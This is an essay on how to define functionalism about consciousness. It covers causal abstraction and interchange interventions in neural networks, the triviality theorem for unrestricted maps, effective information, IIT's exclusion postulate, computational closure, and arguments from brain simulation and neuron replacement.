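Let *L* be the detailed model and *H* the simple one. The test uses two maps. The abstraction map τ (tau) assigns each state of *L* to a state of *H*, as *g* did for physical and algorithmic states. The intervention map ω (omega) pairs each allowed intervention on *L* with an intervention on *H*. If neither model involves chance, the requirement is that, for every allowed intervention *i*,

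τ(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after ω(*i*)

We can intervene on the detailed system, let it run and summarise the result, or we can use ω to translate the intervention and then run the simple model *H*. The two results must match. Total cholesterol fails this test because ω translates two diets with different effects on the heart into the same intervention, "set the total to 240", for which *H* can give only one prediction.

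Rubenstein and colleagues' own definition covers probabilistic models, so it compares probability distributions instead of single states. It also requires every intervention on *H* to have at least one counterpart on *L*. Finally, ω must preserve order, so if one intervention on *L* extends another by fixing more variables, the same must hold of their counterparts on *H*. When suitable maps exist, *H* is an "exact transformation" of *L*.

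### Loopholes in the first definition

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that models with nothing in common could pass the test. Suppose two unrelated machines each start from one fixed condition, no interventions are allowed, and τ maps every state of the first machine to the state that the second one actually reaches. The equation then holds, and it also holds in the other direction. Putnam's treatment of the rock had the same weakness because it considered only one run. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) fixes the same problem in a different framework, where interventions have to match independently of the probabilities.

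Another loophole is that ω can be chosen freely. Suppose lamp 2 copies lamp 1 in one model, and the two lamps are independent in another. The only interventions allowed are switching lamp 1 in the first model and switching both lamps together in the second. If ω pairs "turn on lamp 1" with "turn on both", each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although the lamps are connected only in the first.

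Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by calculating ω from τ. Fixing some low-level variables still leaves a range of low-level states possible, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention leaves exactly that set possible, the two interventions correspond. If no intervention does, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. In the lamp example, τ leaves every state as it is, so "turn on lamp 1" can correspond only to "turn on lamp 1", and the models no longer match. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every state of *H*. Otherwise we could add an imaginary switch to *H* that is always on in practice, and let *H* do anything when the switch is off. A model that meets these conditions is a τ-abstraction.

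A strong abstraction must also have a low-level counterpart for every conceivable intervention on *H*. In Beckers and Halpern's example of an abstraction that isn't strong, a grid has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and *H* records how many are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The two halves overlap, so we can't make the upper half entirely black and the left half entirely white. We can set both counts together if they are compatible, but we can't set one and leave the other free.

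Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, though some variables may be left out, and each group determines one variable of *H*. This is close to Chalmers's requirement that each component of an automaton have its own physical part, but it adds a precise condition on how the parts must behave. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice.

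None of these definitions specifies which interventions on *L* to consider. For example, *L* might describe an object by its mass, height and velocity, and *H* by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone is compatible with any pair of energies, so the calculated ω maps it to no intervention on *H*. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the test fails. Beckers and Halpern keep the abstraction by excluding interventions on the mass alone. They describe the allowed interventions as the ones "that we care about for some reason or other", which leaves a realist about consciousness with the same difficulty as the choice of interface in Kanai and Ma's definitions. Strong abstraction avoids a hand-picked list, but it would reject the abstraction to the two energies.

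### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers who study neural networks mostly use one kind of intervention, the interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the network on a "base" input while setting some internal variables to the values they would have had on a different "source" input.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*, and we think it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which *S* is 9 and the answer is 15. If we are right, replacing *S* in the base run with its value from the source run should give 9 + 3 = 12, which differs from both original answers.

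To carry out the swap, we have to find *S* in the network. Let the network have two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b* + 3*c*  and  *h*₂ = *a* + *b* − *c*

The output is (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2, which equals *a* + *b* + *c*.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| Base, with *h*₁ from the source | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
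| Base, with *h*₂ from the source | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Base, with *S* from the source | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Swapping either unit alone gives the wrong answer, and swapping both gives 15. But the two units together still encode *S*, because (*h*₁ + 3*h*₂)/4 = *a* + *b*, and they also encode *c*, because (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/4 = *c*. We can convert the base values 12 and 0 into *S* = 3 and *c* = 3, change *S* to 9, and convert back. This gives *h*₁ = 18 and *h*₂ = 6, and the network outputs 12.

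One correct prediction is weak evidence. A network that first computed *T* = *b* + *c* and then added *a* would also give 12 if we swapped *T*, since 1 + 11 = 12. With the source (4, 5, 7), swapping *S* still gives 12, but swapping *T* gives 13. The definition requires agreement for every pair of base and source inputs. Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the proportion of correct predictions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how close an abstraction comes to holding.

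For the network in the table, we can rule out *T* without any sampling. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give hidden values of 12 and 0, but *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map from the hidden units can recover *b* + *c*. The test can therefore reject an algorithm that has the same inputs and outputs as the network, which Kanai and Ma's first definition could not do.

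### Finding an algorithm in a trained network

Atticus Geiger and his co-workers applied the theory to neural networks in papers such as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). One of their main examples is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

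*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how Geiger's group looked for this algorithm in a network trained on the task. They could not find groups of neurons that played the roles of the two intermediate comparisons, but they did find the comparisons after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. This is the same sort of step as rewriting *h*₁ and *h*₂ in terms of *S* and *c*.

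Geiger and colleagues use this step in a general account of implementation. A translation redescribes a system's states in new variables, with exactly one new description for each old one. A system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system from an allowed class 𝒞. The class might contain only rotations, or every possible translation.

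If 𝒞 includes the translation that swaps "true" and "false" on every wire, the voltage gate implements both AND and OR. A more important limitation is that the account relates one causal model to another. To apply it to a brain, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we first need a mathematical model of the brain, and somebody has to choose its variables.

The choice of 𝒞 can change the verdict even for a tiny circuit. Suppose a circuit compares the first pair of objects but does nothing with the result. A separate part computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, without comparing the second pair on its own. The second pair matches exactly when the unused result and the final answer agree, so a translation can treat their agreement as the missing comparison. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, we must fix the unused result and rewire the other part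 so that it depends only on the second pair. With enough freedom to rewire, the circuit passes every test for the three-comparison algorithm. Geiger and colleagues expect many readers to deny that it really runs this algorithm. They are inclined to say that it does, and they attribute the reluctance to a sense that the description explains the circuit badly.

They also consider a network that makes one mistake, such as treating a particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements a variant of the three-comparison algorithm that includes the mistake. We may prefer the simpler algorithm because it explains more, and we need it if we want to say that the network misrepresented the pair. But only the variant passes the exact test, so we need some other basis for tolerating error.

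### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when 𝒞 has no limits. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for sentences and digital images.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
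3. From any layer, every output is reachable under some setting of that layer's neurons.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, including chains of them, and not arbitrary settings of the neurons.

An adding network whose hidden layer preserves all three numbers illustrates the idea of the proof. There are only as many hidden states as inputs, and far more real numbers, so a translation can give each hidden state its own code number and write a code for the whole state into every new variable. The variable meant to represent *S* then identifies the entire input, so we can read *a* + *b* from it. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the value of this variable with its value from a run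 on (4, 5, 6). The *S* variable now contains the code for (4, 5, 6), while the others contain the code for (1, 2, 3). That combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so nothing determines which hidden state it should translate back into. We choose one that makes the network output 12, and make the corresponding choice for every other swap.

The right answers to the swaps therefore come from the translation, and the network only outputs them. We could use the same trick for *T*, or for any other way of adding three numbers. The trick doesn't work on the two-unit network because its hidden layer loses information, which violates the second assumption.

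The theorem re-establishes Putnam's conclusion that functionalism implies behaviourism, at least for networks that meet the five assumptions. Chalmers's use of separate parts does not prevent this, because each variable of the algorithm has its own part after the translation.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such translations in practice. They compared three kinds of map: choosing neurons without translating, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and non-linear maps, for which they trained a second, reversible network. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps recovered the comparisons much less accurately in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. Non-linear maps were almost perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the kind of map. Even in a network with random weights, the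 most complex maps predicted more than 80% of swaps correctly. But no map did better than about 50% on an algorithm that copies the first object and then finds the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear maps.

The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and they predicted 100% of swaps correctly in models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter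 model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, which violate its fifth assumption, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments. A model that cannot do a task gives the right answers after a swap because researchers trained the map on those answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps sometimes learn part of the task, since accuracy with a linear map can exceed the model's own. They also trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where its accuracy was low.

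### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues reply in the paper that defends their account, where they accept the theorem and call it an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning some of the maps, but the trouble was mainly with the algorithm that copies the first object. The learned maps for the two comparison-based algorithms were nearly perfect.

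Geiger and colleagues respond mainly by separating implementation from explanation. If we only want to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, a complicated map is as good as a simple one, because we can use it to work out the effect of every intervention in the algorithm. Usually we also want to predict what happens in new cases. If a child judges shapes and faces correctly because she compares each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to succeed with arrows as well, once she can tell up from down. A description that fits only the cases we have already seen would give us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models handle new versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

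The experiment with unfamiliar names supports them, since it showed that a map had fitted its training data without capturing anything general. But the proof gives a map that is correct for every input, so it can't fail on unfamiliar ones, and a functionalist definition is about all possible cases. To exclude that map, we would have to require that a map be learnable from a few examples or simple in some other sense, which is the same kind of restriction as Aaronson's limit on the work a map may do.

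The most popular restriction is to allow only linear maps. A network's next layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract, and Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. The direction of a pattern of activity encodes the symbol, and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position. Linearity also depends on the variables we start from. If a brain represented some quantity as the product of two firing rates, the map from the rates to the quantity would be non-linear, but the map from their logarithms to the quantity's logarithm would be linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to assume linearity, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial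 networks, and from task to task. Deciding case by case is sensible when choosing an explanation, but it doesn't give a realist a fixed limit on maps.

Even if all translations were banned, a network could still implement more than one algorithm. For example, a network could have three hidden units that hold *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output unit that adds all three at once. Suppose the first two hidden units are treated as one group whose value is *a* + *b*. Replacing both with their values from the source (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which agrees with the algorithm that computes *S* first, as does every other swap of the group. If the last two units are grouped instead, every swap agrees with the algorithm that computes *T* first. On Geiger and colleagues' version of constructive abstraction, which allows interventions only on whole groups, the network implements both algorithms, although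 it computes neither partial sum.

A functionalist who thinks that the algorithm determines consciousness has to say whether one of these two algorithms matters, or both, or neither. She can reject a description that wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention, such as the claim that the two-unit network computes *b* + *c*. If she then chooses the most detailed of the remaining descriptions, she will always end up with the low-level model itself, because every model is an exact transformation of itself.

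## Choosing the level of detail

Causal abstraction can rule out a description that makes wrong predictions, but it usually leaves many descriptions of the same system. An engineer can describe a departure board by its voltages, by its processor's instructions or by the passes of selection sort. Each description correctly predicts the effects of interventions at its own level of detail.

A definition of functionalism has to take a position on the level of detail at which systems are compared, because whether two systems are functionally equivalent can depend on it, as with the two laptops running the same Python program. Chandaria and colleagues make this the central question about consciousness in AI systems. Even if we grant that experience depends on a system's organisation, we still have to find the level of detail at which it does.

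A definition could include a rule that selects one level of detail for each system, or it could accept several levels and explain what that means for consciousness. Requiring two systems to match at every level would not help, because the finest level is the physical one and only physical duplicates would match.

### Coarse states that predict coarse states

The least demanding rule is lumpability, also called dynamical closure. A coarse description is lumpable if its present state fixes the probabilities of its next state, so that knowing the finer details would not change them. Kanai and Ma's fifth condition on intrinsic partitions is a deterministic version of this rule that also covers inputs and interventions.

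Suppose a faulty lamp is off, dim or bright at each second, and its next state depends on its present one with these probabilities:

| Present state | Next off | Next dim | Next bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bright | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

We can merge dim and bright and describe the lamp as off or on. A dim lamp and a bright lamp each go off with probability 0.3, so "on" leads to "off" with the same probability in either case, and the description is lumpable. If we instead merge off and bright and describe the lamp as dim or not dim, the description is not lumpable. An off lamp becomes dim with probability 0.1 and a bright lamp with probability 0.6, so the probability of going from "not dim" to "dim" depends on whether the lamp is off or bright.

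There are five ways to group three states, and four of them satisfy the rule. The full description does so automatically, as does the one that merges all three states, since its only state always leads to itself. The other two are "off or on" and "bright or not bright", and neither is a coarser version of the other. "Bright or not bright" merges off and dim, which works because both become bright with probability 0.2.

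Sometimes lumpability excludes no groupings. If a dial has eight positions and stays wherever someone leaves it, its positions can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and all of them pass because every group leads only to itself. But the rule can also exclude too much when applied exactly. If a bright lamp went off with probability 0.31 instead of 0.30, the grouping "off or on" would fail, although engineers would still use it. For a real lamp, the rule would therefore need a tolerance for error.

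### Effective information

To choose among the descriptions that pass, we need a way to rank them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed ranking them by effective information, the measure that favoured the three-level description of the voltage gate. As Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it, we put the system into each of its states with equal probability and work out how much our choice tells us about the next state:

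EI = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the chosen state)

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits. For *k* equally likely outcomes, it is log₂ *k*.

In the four-state form of his standard example, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each, and state 4 always leads to itself. If we start in each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we choose a starting state, the remaining uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for states 1 to 3 and zero for state 4, which averages 1.19 bits. Effective information at the fine grain is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

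If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into A and call the fourth state B, A always leads to A, and B to B. Starting in A half the time and in B half the time gives 1 bit in the first term and zero in the second, so effective information rises to 1 bit. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reports the same two figures. If we choose the level of detail with the most effective information, we therefore choose the two-state description.

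The contrast grows with the number of states. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the fine description has about 0.01 bits of effective information, while the two-state description still has 1 bit. Hoel explains the increase by writing effective information as the product of log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of states, and a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably and distinctly each state produces its effect. In the four-state example, merging states lowers the first factor from 2 to 1 but raises the second from 0.41 to 1. Effective information can also increase without noise. In a deterministic network of six AND gates, where many states lead to the same next state, a coarser description raises it from 2.43 to 3 bits.

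Critics object to the equal probabilities. At the fine grain, we chose state 4 a quarter of the time, but at the coarse grain we chose it, as B, half the time. If we had kept choosing it a quarter of the time, the coarse description would also have had 0.81 bits, so the gain of 0.19 bits comes entirely from choosing state 4 more often. In general, merging states can never increase the information that one state gives about the next unless the starting probabilities change.

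Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that each scale needs its own interventions. Otherwise, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. This argument is a good reason to give a switch's two positions equal weight when we study switches, but it doesn't explain why experience should occur at whichever scale scores highest under that convention.

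Different descriptions may also tie for the highest score. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, point out that maximising effective information gives an objective standard for choosing a level of detail only if the solution is unique. One of Hoel's 2025 examples has eight states in two groups of four. If each state moves at random within its own group, the fine description has 3 − 2 = 1 bit of effective information, and so does the description with one state per group.

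Hoel now treats such cases as evidence against his earlier measure and no longer thinks that a single scale is the right one. His new theory first discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the fine dynamics. One version then divides effective information by log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of states, so that a description doesn't score higher just because it has more states. For the faulty lamp, this changes which description scores highest. The table uses equal starting probabilities and averages the behavior of merged states where it differs.

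| Description of the lamp | Lumpable? | Effective information | Divided by log₂ *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, dim or bright | Yes | 0.170 bits | 0.107 |
| Off or on | Yes | 0.119 bits | 0.119 |
| Bright or not bright | Yes | 0.014 bits | 0.014 |
| Dim or not dim | No | 0.017 bits | Discarded |

The old measure ranks the three-state description first, while the new one ranks "off or on" first. The old measure also ranks "dim or not dim" above "bright or not bright", even though only the latter describes the lamp's behaviour correctly.

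In the new theory, a scale's contribution to a system's causal workings is the amount it adds to the score along a path from fine to coarse. But the lamp has one path through "off or on" and another through "bright or not bright". Hoel suggests following the path with the greatest total gain, which goes through "off or on", but acknowledges that the theory cannot yet combine diverging paths.

Functionalists have another reason to be wary of both measures. If every fine state leads with certainty to a different next state, the fine description has the highest possible score. An isolated system governed by classical mechanics behaves this way, so maximising effective information would place its consciousness at the level of particles. Hoel accepts that coarse scales add nothing in such a case, but replies that only a model of the whole universe could be free of outside disturbance, and nobody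 could intervene on the universe from outside. His reply makes the rule usable for a brain or a lamp. But the amount of disturbance depends on what we count as outside, so the level of detail the rule selects depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

### Keeping only the most integrated grain

Integrated information theory has a stricter rule for selecting a scale. Under its exclusion postulate, as QRI explains, only the scale with the most integrated information counts. A description at any other scale may be accurate, but no experience corresponds to it. The units at the selected scale need not be neurons or transistors, and in extreme cases they could be atoms or even electrons.

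Under the postulate, a digital computer's hardware determines what experience it has, if any. *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*, a 2024 paper by Graham Findlay and co-authors that Kanai and Ma cite, argues that a stored-program computer can simulate another system of on-off units with full functional equivalence and still, according to IIT, not have the same experience. The 117-unit computer that reproduces the four-unit network's outputs is an example, because IIT assesses the computer's circuits and not the program they run. On this view, a perfect simulation of a brain on such a machine could lack the brain's experience.

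Kanai and Ma question two steps in this reasoning: the choice of hardware elements as the units, and exclusion itself. They suggest that a unit could instead be a combination of elements, such as a weighted sum of several hardware variables, and that such units might better capture the computer's own organisation. IIT's formulas could in principle apply to such combinations. Without exclusion, a simulation with the right coarse organisation could be conscious at that grain, regardless of what happens at the finer grain. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted exclusion, but they conclude that the dispute over simulated consciousness depends on it.

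The critics' choice of units may well be too narrow, but allowing arbitrary combinations of units would bring back the problem of unlimited translations. The rule would then have to limit the combinations before it could select a level of detail.

Exclusion, like any rule that keeps only the highest-scoring grain, also conflicts with a main motive for functionalism. The four-state example shows this with effective information. Suppose the system cycles through states 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed order instead of moving among them at random. The coarse description still has 1 bit, since A still leads to A and B to B. But the fine description now has 2 bits instead of 0.81, so the fine grain scores highest. Two systems with exactly the same coarse organisation can therefore have different highest-scoring grains, because the scores also depend on the fine-grained dynamics.

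A functionalist can define *D*(*S*) as the description of *S* at its winning grain. Systems with the same *D* will then have the same consciousness. But replacing neurons with chips that do the same job is no longer guaranteed to preserve experience, because the chips could keep everything the same at the original grain and still make a different grain the winner.

Effective information and integrated information can select different grains, as Ma and Kanai acknowledge. They can also differ on how much of a system to include. Two unconnected memory cells that each keep their value have 2 bits of effective information as a pair and 1 bit each separately, so maximising effective information selects the pair. But the pair has zero integrated information, because splitting it loses nothing.

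### Levels that work like software

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, set out to find every self-contained level of a system, without selecting a best one. When a computer carries out the instruction *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* but not on other details of the transistors. Rosas and colleagues look for levels with this kind of independence in systems that nobody designed.

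They describe a system as a fine-grained process *X* and a coarse-grained process *Z* that we get by applying a map to *X*. *Z* can be self-contained in three senses:

- Informational closure: the history of *X* doesn't help us predict the future of *Z* if we already know the history of *Z*.
- Causal closure: every difference in the past of *X* that matters to the future of *Z* is also visible in the past of *Z*.
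- Computational closure: we can obtain the simplest machine that predicts *Z* by merging states of the simplest machine that predicts *X*.

The states of these machines are the causal states of computational mechanics, which group together histories that give the same predictions about the future. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when *Z* depends only on the present state of *X*. Computational closure does not imply the other two, because a coarse machine can be compatible with the fine one and still omit a distinction that affects its own future.

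This difference matters to anyone who counts interventions as part of a system's organisation. Causal closure requires the merged causal states to predict one another from any starting point (strong lumpability), while computational closure requires this only from certain starting points (weak lumpability). Rosas and colleagues note that computational closure can therefore fail when a system departs from its usual long-run statistics. An intervention can cause such a departure, so a functionalist should prefer causal closure. Even causal closure guarantees the right counterfactuals only if the model of *X* leaves out nothing relevant. Otherwise, the causal states are only the best predictors available.

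Studying machines instead of groupings does remove some spurious levels. Suppose a departure board has a small screen showing random static. No information about the board improves our predictions of the static, so the static is informationally and causally closed. But its past doesn't help predict its future, so its machine has only one state and the method classes it as trivial. Likewise, if the board keeps two identical copies of its list, there are two closed processes but only one machine, so the copies count as computationally equivalent.

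The remaining machines form a hierarchy, ordered from fine to coarse. For the faulty lamp, the three-state machine is at the bottom, a one-state machine is at the top, and the "off or on" and "bright or not bright" machines are side by side between them. Rosas and colleagues propose this hierarchy as a blueprint of a system's functional architecture.

The blueprint is useful for explanation, but it is hard to turn into a definition of functional equivalence. If two systems must have the same whole hierarchy, they must have the same machine at the bottom, which describes the finest level, so a brain and a silicon copy would almost never match. If sharing one level is enough, all systems match, because they all have the one-state machine. Excluding that machine doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a second lamp only switches between off and on, and a third only between bright and not bright,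 both with the first lamp's probabilities. The first lamp shares a level with each of the others, but the second and third share none. Sharing a level is therefore not transitive, as a criterion for having the same experience must be.

Hoel makes a different objection, that closure shows a coarse description is a valid compression of the fine one but not that the coarse level contributes anything. If a system has eight states and never leaves the one it is in, merging them into two groups of four is valid but adds nothing to the causal structure. The review *Emergence* (2025) likewise finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the idea that emergence involves something new. Rosas and colleagues can reply that they wanted to find out which computations take place at which level, and that closure does this. Hoel's objection is stronger against a theory of consciousness, which must explain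 why some closed levels have experiences and the dial's 4,140 groupings do not.

### Accepting several grains

None of these rules gives functionalists a level that is both unique and independent of everything below it. In their June paper, Kanai and Ma call grain selection the point where their framework is "least settled" and list integrated information, effective information and the study of mechanisms under intervention as possible ways to settle it.

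They add that their main results don't depend on the answer, because the preservation theorem covers only what follows once someone has fixed a grain. But the theorem's assumption about *Q*, written out in full, is that *Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*, Π)), where *P* is the system and Π is a partition at some grain. Only the right side mentions Π, so if *F* gives "conscious" at one grain and "not conscious" at another, the formula gives no definite answer about *P*. A definition of functionalism therefore has to specify the grain, even though the theorem can leave it open.

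The alternative is to include every grain. Kanai and Ma suggest that a system might be conscious at more than one grain at once. In the notation used for Marr's levels, a system in physical state *s* would have a separate experience *f*(*g*(*s*)) for each admissible map *g*, rather than a single experience *c*(*s*). An experience at a coarse grain would then depend only on the organisation at that grain, so replacing neurons with equivalent chips would preserve it, even if the chips added or removed experiences at finer grains.

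This restores what exclusion takes away, but it implies a large number of minds. If a person's brain has suitable organisation both at the grain of single neurons and at the grain of groups of neurons, the same head may contain two experiences. When the person says "my tooth hurts", the causes of those words can be described at either level, so we can't tell from the report whether there is one pain or two. This isn't contradictory, but it leaves the definition incomplete. Functionalists would no longer need a rule for selecting a single grain, but they would still need one for deciding which grains are admissible, because lumpability alone would admit far too many.

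### Whether most systems have an algorithm

QRI argues that if an algorithmic description must approximately determine the full physical description while being much simpler, then most systems have no algorithmic description, because arbitrary messages cannot be compressed. In QRI's view, the problem is therefore often worse than having too many descriptions.

The premise about messages can be proved by counting. There are 2⁸ = 256 strings of eight bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 descriptions of at most four bits, including the empty one. Each description can stand for only one string, so at least 225 of the 256 strings have no description that short.

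The result is more extreme for longer strings. Of all 1,000-bit strings, fewer than one in 500 have a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ have a description half as long. Using a different description language changes which strings are compressible, but it cannot increase the number of short descriptions.

The step from messages to physical systems is much weaker. The theorem counts all strings equally, but physical systems obey laws, and most conceivable histories break them. Imagine a row of 1,000 cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Written out in full, 10,000 steps take 10 million bits. But we can reconstruct them from the first row (1,000 bits), the rule (eight bits) and a short program for applying it. Even if the first row is completely random, the history compresses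 to less than a thousandth of its length. If chance affects every step, we also have to record the random outcomes, so we save less.

This refutes the claim that the result about systems follows immediately from the result about messages. But it doesn't give functionalists the abstract description they want. The compressed history leaves nothing out, so it is still a description of the finest level, only shorter.

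Abstract descriptions discard information, and QRI allows for this by requiring only an approximate match. But allowing errors changes the counting argument. If up to 100 of the 1,000 bits may be wrong, a typical random string can be described in a little over half as many bits. If up to 250 may be wrong, about a fifth of the original number is enough. Whether a random string has a "substantially simpler" approximate description therefore depends on how much error we allow and how much simpler the description must be, and QRI specifies neither.

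A useful abstraction need not approximate the full physical description. Hoel uses the example of a thermostat in a room. Countless arrangements of the air molecules give the same reading of 20°C, so we can infer almost nothing from the temperature about where any particular molecule is. The temperature is a poor compressed record of the molecules, but it is the right variable for predicting what the thermostat will do. Similarly, a functionalist wants a description whose states predict one another and the system's behaviour, even if she can't recover the position of every atom from it.

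QRI could make a better argument from lumpability. The lamp can be described as off or on only if two probabilities are exactly equal. If we chose all the lamp's probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of those two being equal would be zero, and the same goes for every other grouping except the finest and the coarsest. In this sense, nearly all possible random systems have no exact abstract level between the complete description and the empty one.

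But probabilities in nature don't arise this way either. Air molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, they mostly affect their neighbours, and their collisions quickly even out local differences. Regularities like these make temperature work as a variable, at least approximately. So how common approximate levels are depends on the physics and on the tolerance we set, and a theorem about arbitrary strings cannot settle it.

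Functionalists also don't need most systems to have an algorithmic description. If a boulder has none, they can conclude that it isn't conscious. QRI's claim would count against them only if brains lacked one too.

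## Whether a brain has a suitable abstract level

Engineers design computers to have abstract levels. For example, a processor keeps its voltages for 0 and 1 so far apart that programmers can ignore the transistors. Nobody designed the brain, but a general definition of functionalism has to cover brains above all, since they are the systems we are most sure are conscious. If a description of a brain were accurate only when it included every molecule, no machine made of other materials could satisfy it, and we could learn little about machines from functionalism. Two well-known arguments for functionalism assume that brains have a level more abstract than the molecular one.

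### Simulating a brain

QRI sets out the first argument in order to reject it. The argument rests on three assumptions: dual-aspect monism; physicalism, which here means that nothing non-physical affects the brain; and the claim that a computer can calculate the laws of physics, at least approximately. It has three steps:

1. A computer can simulate a human brain perfectly, because the brain is physical and physics is computable.
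2. Since the simulation is perfect, it is functionally identical to the brain.
3. By dual-aspect monism, the simulation has the same consciousness as the brain.

QRI accepts dual-aspect monism and physicalism but disputes step 2. Its example is a soap bubble, which is round because the forces on every particle of its surface balance when it forms a sphere. A computer can simulate the bubble by calculating these forces, but the forces themselves are absent. Suppose the program divides the surface into 10,000 patches. In the bubble, neighbouring patches pull on one another continually, whereas the processor in an ordinary computer reads the numbers for one patch, works out its new position and stores the result before moving on to the next. If brains rely on processes like those in the bubble, a brain and its simulation will differ in the same way.

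The bubble and its simulation do share some abstract descriptions, such as a list of the patches' positions over time, and a functionalist can claim that one of these is the one that matters. But "functionally identical" has no definite meaning until she specifies which. Objecting that an unconscious simulation would be a philosophical zombie doesn't help because, as QRI points out, a zombie is by definition physically identical to a human but without experience, whereas a simulation matches a brain only in its inputs and outputs.

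### Replacing the neurons

The second argument does specify its description. In a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which QRI quotes, a character named Albert imagines replacing all the neurons in someone's head with tiny robotic ones. These have the same connections and local input-output behaviour as the originals, and analogous internal states and learning rules. The abstract description is therefore the network of neurons, meaning which cells connect to which and how each responds to its inputs. The robotic neurons actually send signals to one another, so the soap bubble objection does not apply.

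This argument assumes that the local behaviour of all the neurons, taken together, approximately captures the causal workings of the brain, rather than that physics is computable. QRI considers the argument valid but denies this assumption. Neurons also generate an electromagnetic field, which on one hypothesis is the physical basis of consciousness. If so, chips that copied only local behaviour would disrupt the field, and QRI expects that the person would observably die. If the chips also preserved the field, the person would survive, but QRI says this wouldn't support functionalism, because the physical basis of consciousness would still be there.

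A third possibility is that a computer calculates how the missing field would have affected each neuron and radios the result to the chips, which adjust their signals accordingly. The person then behaves as before. QRI could use the soap bubble analogy again and reply that the field is computed but absent. But then a large change in consciousness would make no difference to behaviour, and QRI says that such a case would call into question whether consciousness had any effects.

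That worry isn't decisive either. A mechanical heart valve can replace a living one, but that doesn't show that the living valve had no effects. Consciousness might likewise have effects that something unconscious could produce. So the argument needs a further reason to think that experience stays the same when behaviour does.

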